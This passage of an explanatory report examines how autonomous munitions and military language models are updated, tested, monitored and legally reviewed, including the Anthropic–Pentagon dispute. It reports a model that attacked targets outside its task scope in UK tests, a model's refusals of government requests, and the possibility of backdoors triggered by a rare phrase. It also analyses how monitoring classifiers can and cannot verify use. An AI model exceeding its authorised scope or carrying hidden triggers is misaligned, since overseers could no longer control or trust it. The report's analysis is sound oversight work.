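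No direct replication with weapon crews appears to be public, and later studies of other tasks support the finding only in part. In *What Lies Beneath* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using one of two recognition models, which could change without notice. Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%, but people using the newer model found 63% of the matches available to them, and people using the older one found 56%. Most of the model's improvement therefore did not carry over to the people using it, though the update did no clear harm. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error in teams of people and AI.

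Crews are therefore unlikely to notice an unannounced update. The unit should tell them that the software has changed and show them which objects the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

### Monitoring and returning to an earlier version

Once a version is in service, engagement logs provide most of the evidence about it. A useful log records the hashes of the software and settings, the estimated position and time, the camera image and its score, every change of operating state, and every command that a monitor blocked. Without the hashes, a developer who receives ten reports of false engagements can't tell whether they came from one version or several.

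A munition that destroys itself in an attack also destroys its log, unless it has already transmitted the data. If a jammer has cut the link, the data from the last seconds, which investigators often need most, will be missing. If the munition comes back, investigators can more easily recover its logs of rejected targets and aborted attacks, but these don't cover the attacks that went ahead.

Alarms can warn a unit when conditions no longer match those in the tests, but the choice of measurement matters. In the earlier example, with 200 civilian trucks for every radar vehicle, the munition accepts about 1.9 of every 201 objects, or 0.95%. If refugees double the number of trucks, it accepts

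(0.9 + 400 × 0.005) / 401 ≈ 0.72%.

The share of accepted objects that are radar vehicles has fallen from 47% to 31%, yet the acceptance rate has also fallen. An alarm triggered by a rise in acceptances would not go off, but a count of vehicles in the box would show that traffic had doubled.

Incident reports should cover near misses as well as false engagements and go to every unit with the same software version. The Dhahran case suggests that a useful warning includes the affected versions, the condition that triggers the fault, with a specific number, and something the crew can do straight away.

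The unit may then want to return to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. This is quickest if the munition already stores that version, since a replacement file could take as long to arrive as the one for Dhahran did. But the counter that blocks old releases would block this one too. The approving office can avoid this by signing the old software again under a higher number.

A rollback also restores the old version's faults. Returning to the munition's old classifier would remove 50 errors per 10,000 forbidden objects but bring back 70 others. The old software may also not suit newer hardware. If the rotor-driven munition's higher speed comes from new motors, version 1's boundary monitor would brake too late. Officials therefore need to test the old software on the new hardware before they release the update. It may sometimes be safer to keep the new version and use a signed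 settings file to switch off only the faulty function, such as the re-attack mode.

After a bad update is rolled back, the crew's trust may recover more slowly than the software. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty (2023)* describes an experiment in which participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After ten answers with reliable confidence scores, some participants saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores, then 45 more with reliable scores. Their bets stayed significantly lower after the scores became reliable again, and they were worse at judging when the AI was right. A crew that still distrusts the weapon might override a correct abort.

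## Restraints in language models supplied to armed forces

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that responds to written requests with answers, computer code or commands. It can affect what a munition attacks without being installed on it. Staff can use a model to help plan operations and choose targets, and a model with access to other software can carry out a series of tasks without further direction. If a planner asks a model to turn an order into a boundary file for the hypothetical munition, and the model draws the box around the wrong road, the munition will enforce that box exactly as drawn.

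Much of the public evidence concerns Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Neither account describes what the model did, so it is unclear whether it helped choose targets.

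### Four layers of restraint

Suppliers and customers can restrain a language model in four ways. The first is for developers to train the model to refuse some requests and to be careful with others. This trained behaviour exists only in the model's weights, as with the munition's image classifier.

The second is a set of instructions that the supplier or customer places ahead of every request, such as "Do not propose targets within 500 metres of a hospital". The model processes this text along with the request, but nothing forces it to comply.

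The third layer consists of separate classifiers, which are models that examine requests and answers and may be able to block them. They do a similar job to the runtime monitors described earlier, but they have to classify text by its meaning, which is much harder to do reliably than measuring a distance.

Contract terms, the fourth layer, limit what the customer may do with the model. They work only if the customer complies or somebody detects a breach.

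The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes all of these layers for Claude except deployment instructions. The three it describes differ between the commercial model and Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | When a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Training to follow human values and intentions | A dedicated model for national security work | Reset completely |
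| Deployment instructions | Depend on the product | No public description | Same text, but the new model may apply it differently |
| Classifiers | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything | Can stay the same, but may suit the new model's answers less well |
| Contract terms | The full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Unchanged, unless the contract names a particular model |

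Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, so every release carries the same risk of new errors as retraining the munition's classifier.

The layers that stay the same also need new tests. Suppose a mission map shows no hospitals. The old model might respond to the 500-metre instruction with a question about where the hospitals are, while the new one proceeds as if there were none. The instruction file would have the same hash in both cases.

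The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before they approve it for use. They give it requests that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and it can't see what military users ask the model afterwards.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was mainly about contract terms. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy that ordered an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *When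 the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, later pointed out that the threat to use the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

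Anthropic did not accept. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or other subversion of a system by "an adversary" | Action by "any person" that could deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
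| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

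Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public by late November.

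### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or model are acceptable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that terms stricter than the law would give the company "an operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander with a minute to respond to an attack could hardly make such a call.

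Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

Others defended the Pentagon without accusing Anthropic of sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. The appeals court largely accepted this kind of argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He added that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

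On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is much broader than the two bans in the court record. He may have meant the company's commercial terms, which are stricter than those it agreed with the Pentagon's suppliers.

### Anthropic's case and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued to Michael against autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule them out. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another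 supplier.

Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not the covert sabotage that § 3252 covers. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, took a similar view of the other law. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her objection to treating "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. In its request for a new hearing, Anthropic warns that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

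The two sides were often discussing different kinds of restraint. Lin recorded that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas quoted the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be correct, because the ban on autonomous warfare is in the contract while many refusals come from training.

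The Pentagon had some reason to worry about refusals. The appellate record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to the PJ Media opinion article *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In 2025, Claude also refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. Deleting the two disputed terms from the contract would not make a model answer requests that its training leads it to refuse, or make Claude better at telling a radar vehicle from a lorry.

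The government's point about hidden changes is also technically sound, though it isn't specific to Anthropic. A developer could train a model to misbehave only after a rare phrase, which ordinary test requests would almost never contain. Lin found that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, but this does not show that the tests would work. She also noted that many other suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

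If the appeals court's reading of § 4713 means that a supplier can lose its military business over a restraint it disclosed openly, other suppliers may be less willing to document theirs. Testers would then have less to check a new version against.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI claims it can verify its limits on military use because its models run in the cloud, where its classifiers can check how people use them. Anthropic has no equivalent check on Claude Gov because it cannot see the risk scores that the model's monitor records.

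In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he headed a competitor and was in the middle of a dispute, but there are independent reasons to doubt how much the arrangement can verify.

Cloud deployment rules out some uses. A munition that has lost its communications link can't query a model in a data centre, so the model could not choose a target during the final dive through heavy jamming, though it could still have produced the target list before launch.

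The classifiers examine text, which may not show whether a use is forbidden. Suppose a user asks the model to rank 12 vehicles by military value. An officer might review the ranking before anyone acts on it, or a program might send it straight to a munition. The request could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, OpenAI would need to know what happens to the answer after it leaves the cloud.

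False alarms are a further problem. Suppose military users make a million requests a day and 10 of them break the limits. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests would flag 9 violations and about 1,000 lawful requests. If it blocked everything it flagged, about 1,000 lawful tasks would fail each day, which the Pentagon says it cannot accept. If it only recorded them, people with the right security clearance would have to review more than 1,000 requests a day to find the 9 violations.

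### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

In June 2026, three months after breaking with Anthropic, the administration issued NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered new rules on autonomous weapons and set a general rule for suppliers. National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system that US missions rely on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

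The rule covers what a supplier could do, so a company would break it by having an off switch, even if it never used it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls it a ban on "kill switches". The rule binds agencies directly and suppliers only through their contracts. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

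The memorandum's phrase about knowledge and approval could apply to all the banned capabilities or only to modification. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it as also covering disabling and degrading, which would let a supplier keep an off switch that the government had approved. If the phrase applies only to modification, an off switch would be banned even with the government's approval. The memorandum also does not define a material modification.

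Suppose a supplier discovers that its newest model sometimes proposes targets outside its assigned area. How quickly the supplier can fix this depends on which layer it changes.

| Correction | What the supplier has to do | Main difficulty under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Train and deliver a replacement | The faulty model stays in use until the government approves the new one |
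| Add a deployment instruction | Change a few lines of text | A few lines can change behaviour a great deal, so the change may be material |
| Tighten a classifier in the supplier's cloud | Change a threshold | A classifier that can block requests may itself be a capability to "prevent use" |
| Change the contract | Negotiate | The government has to agree anyway |

A supplier that delivers a finished model, as Anthropic does, can easily comply with the clause because it has no access to the model after delivery. OpenAI's claim is harder to reconcile with the clause. If its classifiers can block military requests, OpenAI needs at least the government's approval for them, and under the narrower reading it could not have them at all. If the classifiers only record requests, they probably do not conflict with the clause, but they can reveal a violation, not prevent it.

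The clause also helps anyone who wants to verify restraints, because it prevents a supplier from secretly weakening one and should leave a record of every material change. But the government also decides whether to approve a stricter restraint, and it could approve a looser one without telling anyone outside. As a compromise, the government could approve a range in advance. The supplier could then tighten a classifier within that range immediately if it reported each change, but would still need separate approval to loosen it.

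NSPM-11 bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this does not settle Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is still lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a broader criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

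### Staying within scope from one model to the next

The best public evidence that a model's restraint can weaken between versions comes from cybersecurity tests rather than weapons tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave OpenAI's models tasks in simulated computer networks. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No one had asked the models to make these attacks, which involved tampering with software that other computers would install.

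The difference is probably not due to chance, though this depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks, and two equally restrained models would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The institute counted only completed attacks, so the increase may partly reflect greater skill. GPT-5.6 Sol might have tried to leave its scope more than 6.3% of the time and sometimes failed. The cause of the increase matters little to the owner of the attacked computer, but a developer would need to know it, because a model held back only by a lack of skill may leave its scope more often as its skill improves.

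The testers had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, one of the model's protective layers, so the public product would probably have made fewer such attacks. A military customer's version might be closer to the one tested, since Claude Gov's monitor, for instance, cannot block anything.

The tests show that a newer and more capable model can be worse at keeping to the limits of its task, so it is unsafe to assume that a planning model that kept to the munition's permitted area in one version will do so in the next. The tests involved no weapon or military target, and the percentages cannot predict how often a model would propose a strike outside a permitted area.

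OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company shelved the public release planned for October partly for this reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A developer's test can therefore stop a release if the developer chooses to act on the result.

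Testers need to measure how often a model refuses lawful requests as well as how often it refuses forbidden ones. The public accounts of Claude's refusals of government requests give examples but no rates, and a single rate covering both kinds of request could mislead. Testers could give two versions of a model the same 1,000 lawful military requests and 1,000 forbidden ones, then compare the versions' refusal rates on each set.

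| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful requests refused | 120 | 40 |
| Forbidden requests refused | 990 | 970 |
| Forbidden requests answered | 10 | 30 |

A commander would notice that the new version refuses a third as many lawful requests, but users who ask only for lawful things would never find out that it also answers three times as many forbidden ones. The change would look modest in the overall refusal rate, which would fall from 55.5% to 50.5%.

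## Review by independent testers, lawyers and auditors

A developer who tests a new version usually wants it released, and so does the unit waiting for it. States therefore give part of the checking to people outside the programme. The table describes these reviewers, based mainly on the US model.

| Who checks | What they see | When they act | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Test plans, trial data and sometimes the trained model | Before full production, and after some later changes | It can reject a test plan, but officials can field a weapon that did badly |
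| Weapon safety board | Hazard analyses, and evidence about software that arms or fires the weapon | Before live firing and fielding, and after significant changes | Usually, unless a senior official formally accepts the risk |
| Military lawyers | A description of the weapon, its intended use and test results | During development or purchase | Usually, if they find the weapon unlawful |
| Inspector general | Almost any record in the department | After a complaint, or on the inspector's own initiative | No |
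| Audit office | Records and interviews | Mostly when legislators ask | No |
| Legislature | Reports, briefings and hearings | During the yearly budget, or after an incident | Yes, by law or by withholding money, but rarely in time for one version |

These powers are strongest before the first release. Under US law, a major weapon programme cannot enter full-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and the test director has reported to Congress. The law sets no equivalent requirement for each later software release.

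Safety boards review later changes, but mainly for hazards such as an explosion at the wrong moment. The US Navy's board for explosive weapons would look closely at the hypothetical munition's re-attack mode, because the munition would resume its search with a live warhead. The board would have less reason to check whether the classifier confuses lorries with radar vehicles.

### The test office's manual for AI

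The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans and oversees the trials, which test agencies in each service run. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the office's procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers must also keep an independent set that developers never see. This set has to include kinds of object missing from the training data and should grow over time. For instance, testers could add the lorry with the folded crane.

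The manual also brings back regression testing, which the Pentagon removed from the autonomy directive in 2023. Test plans must state how often developers train a model and what "testing, regression, and validation processes" each training requires. They must also track how the inputs and outputs of AI components change between versions. After fielding, however, the program manager sets the criteria for new tests and is also responsible for delivering the weapon on time.

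The manual does not cover generative AI, including the language models in the previous section. It also excludes reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method commonly used to train agents that fly aircraft. The office planned to add both when test methods had matured.

### The staff cut of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected the change to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025).

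Sources disagree on how many people the office had before the cut. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94, of whom 82 were civilians. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the authorised civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 posts before the cut and also cites GAO. The 82 may be people in post, while the other two figures count authorised posts, but that would not explain the gap between 89 and 126.

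The recovery since then has been uneven. By GAO's count, posts in cyber assessment fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9, while posts in land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5.

The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but the average per authorised civilian still rose from 3.0 before the staff cut to 3.8 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter quotes GAO's finding that some staff received programmes in fields they did not know. The staff cut also ended the office's support from a contractor that held its central test data, and staff struggled to oversee programmes for about two months without that support.

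Fast-track programmes get the least attention. The US "middle tier" procurement route is for weapons that the services want to prototype or field within about five years. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and GAO raised concerns that the services might be using fast routes to avoid operational tests. Public sources do not make clear how many of the efforts the office did not oversee are autonomous weapons.

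The services' own test agencies still run the trials, so testing continues despite the cut to the central office. The staff numbers are not evidence that any faulty weapon has reached troops. But by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress the analysis behind the cut.

The office's position is still insecure. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By 31 July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports were also no longer on its website.

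### Testing by the command that builds the force

The Pentagon's plans for a new autonomous warfare command may bring testing closer to the people who field the weapons. A legal summary in the National Law Review lists an existing joint task force as the organisation for "operational testing, training and deployment" of autonomous systems. It adds that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests.

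This arrangement has advantages, because people who use drones every day know how they fail and could report a fault to the developer the day they find it. It is also less unusual than it sounds, because each service's test agency already belongs to the service that buys the weapon. However, those agencies answer to the head of the service, not to the officials who run the weapon programmes.

Public accounts do not make clear whether the new command's testers would have the same separation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces, and none of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing. Testers would find it hard to recommend a delay if their promotions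 depended on a commander with that deadline.

The same Senate bill would make the central test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The two provisions could work together if the command ran the trials and an adequately staffed test office approved the plans and held the independent test images. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, so the command might gain a role in testing without the bill's added check.

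### Weapons legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, but the US and Israel are not. The US has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Researchers usually count only about 20 states with a known, regular procedure for these reviews. The number may be higher, since the treaty does not require states to publish anything.

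The article covers a "new" weapon and does not mention updates. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to also review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function. The re-attack mode would clearly meet that test. It is less clear whether a retrained classifier would, because its function is still to recognise radar vehicles even if it now accepts different objects.

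Lawyers must ask, among other things, whether the crew can direct the weapon at a specific military target. The answer can depend on a figure that the lawyers never receive. In the earlier example, radar vehicles made up 99.4% of accepted objects on the test range but 47% on a busy road. A lawyer who saw only the first figure could approve a weapon that attacks more trucks than radar vehicles on busy roads. With both figures, the lawyer could approve it on condition that planners keep it away from heavy civilian traffic.

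Some legal scholars propose continuous review for systems that learn. Lawyers and engineers would agree on measurable limits before fielding, and engineers would test each update against them. An update within the limits would keep its approval, and any other would go back to the lawyers. This resembles Allen's proposal for retrained weapons and has the same weakness, which is that small changes could add up. It also relies on engineers to turn legal duties into numbers. They can do this for an error rate, but it is much harder for a rule such as the duty to take feasible precautions.

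Continuous review also doesn't work for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because the weapon may change between its last review and its next attack. The simplest solution is to freeze the model before launch and use any data the weapon records to train the next version.

### JSP 936 in Britain

Britain is a party to the protocol and has a team of military lawyers who review weapons. Its wider rules for defence AI are in JSP 936, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 to put its five ethical principles from 2022 into practice. Under the principle on reliability, the ministry must regularly review and test a system's performance limits, particularly if the system learns or moves to a new context.

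The US directive requires a new senior review only if a weapon "substantially differs" from the approved one. The British approach relies less on classifying each change. A regular review could also detect changes in the surroundings, such as the refugees' trucks in the earlier example.

JSP 936 is less specific about what to test. It has no counterpart to the US rule on new operating states, and it doesn't appear to define how large a change must be to need fresh approval. The project team assesses the ethical risks and refers the serious ones to senior officials, who may never hear about an update if the team underestimates its effect.

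### Three levels of access

What an auditor can establish depends on how much of the weapon's software and records the auditor can examine.

| Access | What an auditor could find in the munition | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Errors on cases the auditor thinks of, such as the crane lorry | Faults in sequences nobody tried, and the reason for any error |
| Logs and test records | A dive in minute 34, or 50 new errors behind a better average | Anything the developer did not record or chose to leave out |
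| Code, model and training data | A path that skips the clock check, or test images that the model has already seen | Which settings a unit loads, and how the classifier will label every possible object |

An auditor who sees only the software's outputs can prove that it has a fault but can't rule faults out. Even 299 correct results in a row would be no evidence about a second dive.

Test records are useful only if they include the result for each image, because the total can stay the same when a new version fixes some errors and makes others. The records can also show how many candidate models the developer tried before one passed.

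Full access can overturn a result that looks sound in the records. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were also in the new classifier's training data, and all 80 of its errors were on the other 8,000. Its error rate on images it had never seen would then be

80 / 8,000 = 1.0%,

which is the same as the old classifier's rate of 100 in 10,000. The apparent improvement would have come from images the model had already learned.

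The US manual is meant to provide this third level. Program managers must give testers the training data, and testers help write contract terms that provide access to the trained parameters and the developer's computing environment. If a contract lacks those terms, testers may have to negotiate for access or do without it. The Senate bill would help auditors at the second level by requiring weapons to record what the Arms Control Association describes as "target selection data and logic".

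### A safety case for the munition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. British military projects have long used them. For an autonomous weapon, engineers could write one claim for each restriction and attach the evidence for the current version. The table shows what would happen to version 1's evidence if version 2 had a retrained classifier, a re-attack mode and a speed of 50 metres per second instead of 40.

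| Claim | Evidence for version 1 | Status for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside the box | It turns 200 m from the edge and needs 163 m | Expired, because it now needs 255 m |
| It never dives after minute 30 | A model check of seven operating states | Expired, because there are now eight |
| It dives only at radar vehicles | Error rates on 10,000 stored images | Expired, though testers can reuse the images |
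| It obeys an abort command during a dive | Trials down to a height of 38 m | Expired, because it now needs about 54 m to pull out |
| It aborts if it loses its link | Jamming trials in each airborne state | Partly expired, because no trial covers the re-attack state |
| It accepts only genuine authorisations | Tests with forged messages | Still valid if the radio and the code are unchanged |

Engineers can partly automate this check. If each piece of evidence lists the hashes of the files and the model numbers of the parts it depends on, a program can mark it as expired when any of them changes. Some evidence depends on circumstances outside the weapon, such as the number of civilian trucks on a road, so it also needs an expiry date or a condition that somebody monitors.

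A safety case can also create false confidence, because the people who write it usually want approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent adviser had also failed to check the safety case properly. A reviewer should therefore try to disprove at least some of the claims, for instance by rerunning the path check instead of reading a report that it passed.

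### Secrecy, confidentiality and speed

The main objection to outside review is that it could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. An enemy who knew that the munition needed a confidence score of 0.90, or which lorries it confused with radar vehicles, could more easily hide from it or provoke a false attack. One reply is that reviewers with security clearance can examine the details and publish only whether a version had its tests and who approved it. This requires secure rooms as well as cleared people, and the test office is short of both. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO found that limited access to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

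Companies worry that a reviewer could pass their code or training data to a competitor. A reviewer could work on the company's premises and take away only the results. The government could also buy broader rights. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House and Senate versions of the next defence bill both make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights normally let the government use and share technical material for its own purposes, but not commercially. Field discusses them alongside rules on repairs, so they may not extend to training data. The Senate version also does not address how they would apply to subcontractors.

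The objection that review is too slow is harder to answer. If a developer releases a version every eight weeks, a six-month review will be about three versions behind. Reviewers could approve tests in advance, run the automated ones on every release and examine only the evidence that has expired. They would also need to join earlier. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its two largest procurement routes mostly did not reflect good practice such as involving testers early. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Some of the delay that critics blame on testers may therefore come from involving them late.

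In an emergency, a commander may reasonably decide to use a version before its review ends. Legislators can at least require officials to record and report such decisions.

### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon has three reporting duties on autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

- It must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons.
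- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- It must notify Congress of any waiver of the directive.

Under the first duty, the committees should know about a new edition of the directive even if the Pentagon has not published it. Under the second, the Pentagon must list, with dates, the weapons it has approved, refused or excused from review and those still under review, according to *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress's defence act for 2026 added legal reviews to the annual report and created the duty to report waivers. The Pentagon has 30 days to explain why it issued a waiver, which weapon the waiver covers and how long it should last, according to AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The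 notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

These reports could easily omit a weakened restraint. If officials decide that an existing approval covers a retrained classifier, they have no new approval or waiver to report, and the committees would see the same weapon on the list as the year before. The committees could detect the change only if the list included the software version in service and the date of its last full test.

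Reports of failures would also help. The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and put the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. On 22 July 2026 the House passed its own bill, which includes a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its version, short of the 60 votes needed.

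In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If this Congress does not finish before the next one meets in January, the bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to introduce new ones.

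## Verifying restrictions between states

An inspector at a foreign air base can count, photograph and measure munitions, but this will not show which version the base has if versions 1 and 2 of the hypothetical munition differ only in their files. The host could also display version 1 during the visit and load version 2 afterwards. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. Armed forces would also consider an inspection of their software much too intrusive.

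Older treaties relied on features that take longer to change. European states exchanged photographs of their tanks, along with each type's weight and the calibre of its main gun. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles could work similarly, because an inspector can see a bomb bay or a mounting point under a wing. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect these countries to give them up.

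### What the UN expert group agreed

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that contains the mines protocol described earlier. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. A group of governmental experts began drafting a "set of elements" for a possible agreement in 2024 and adopted it on 4 September 2026.

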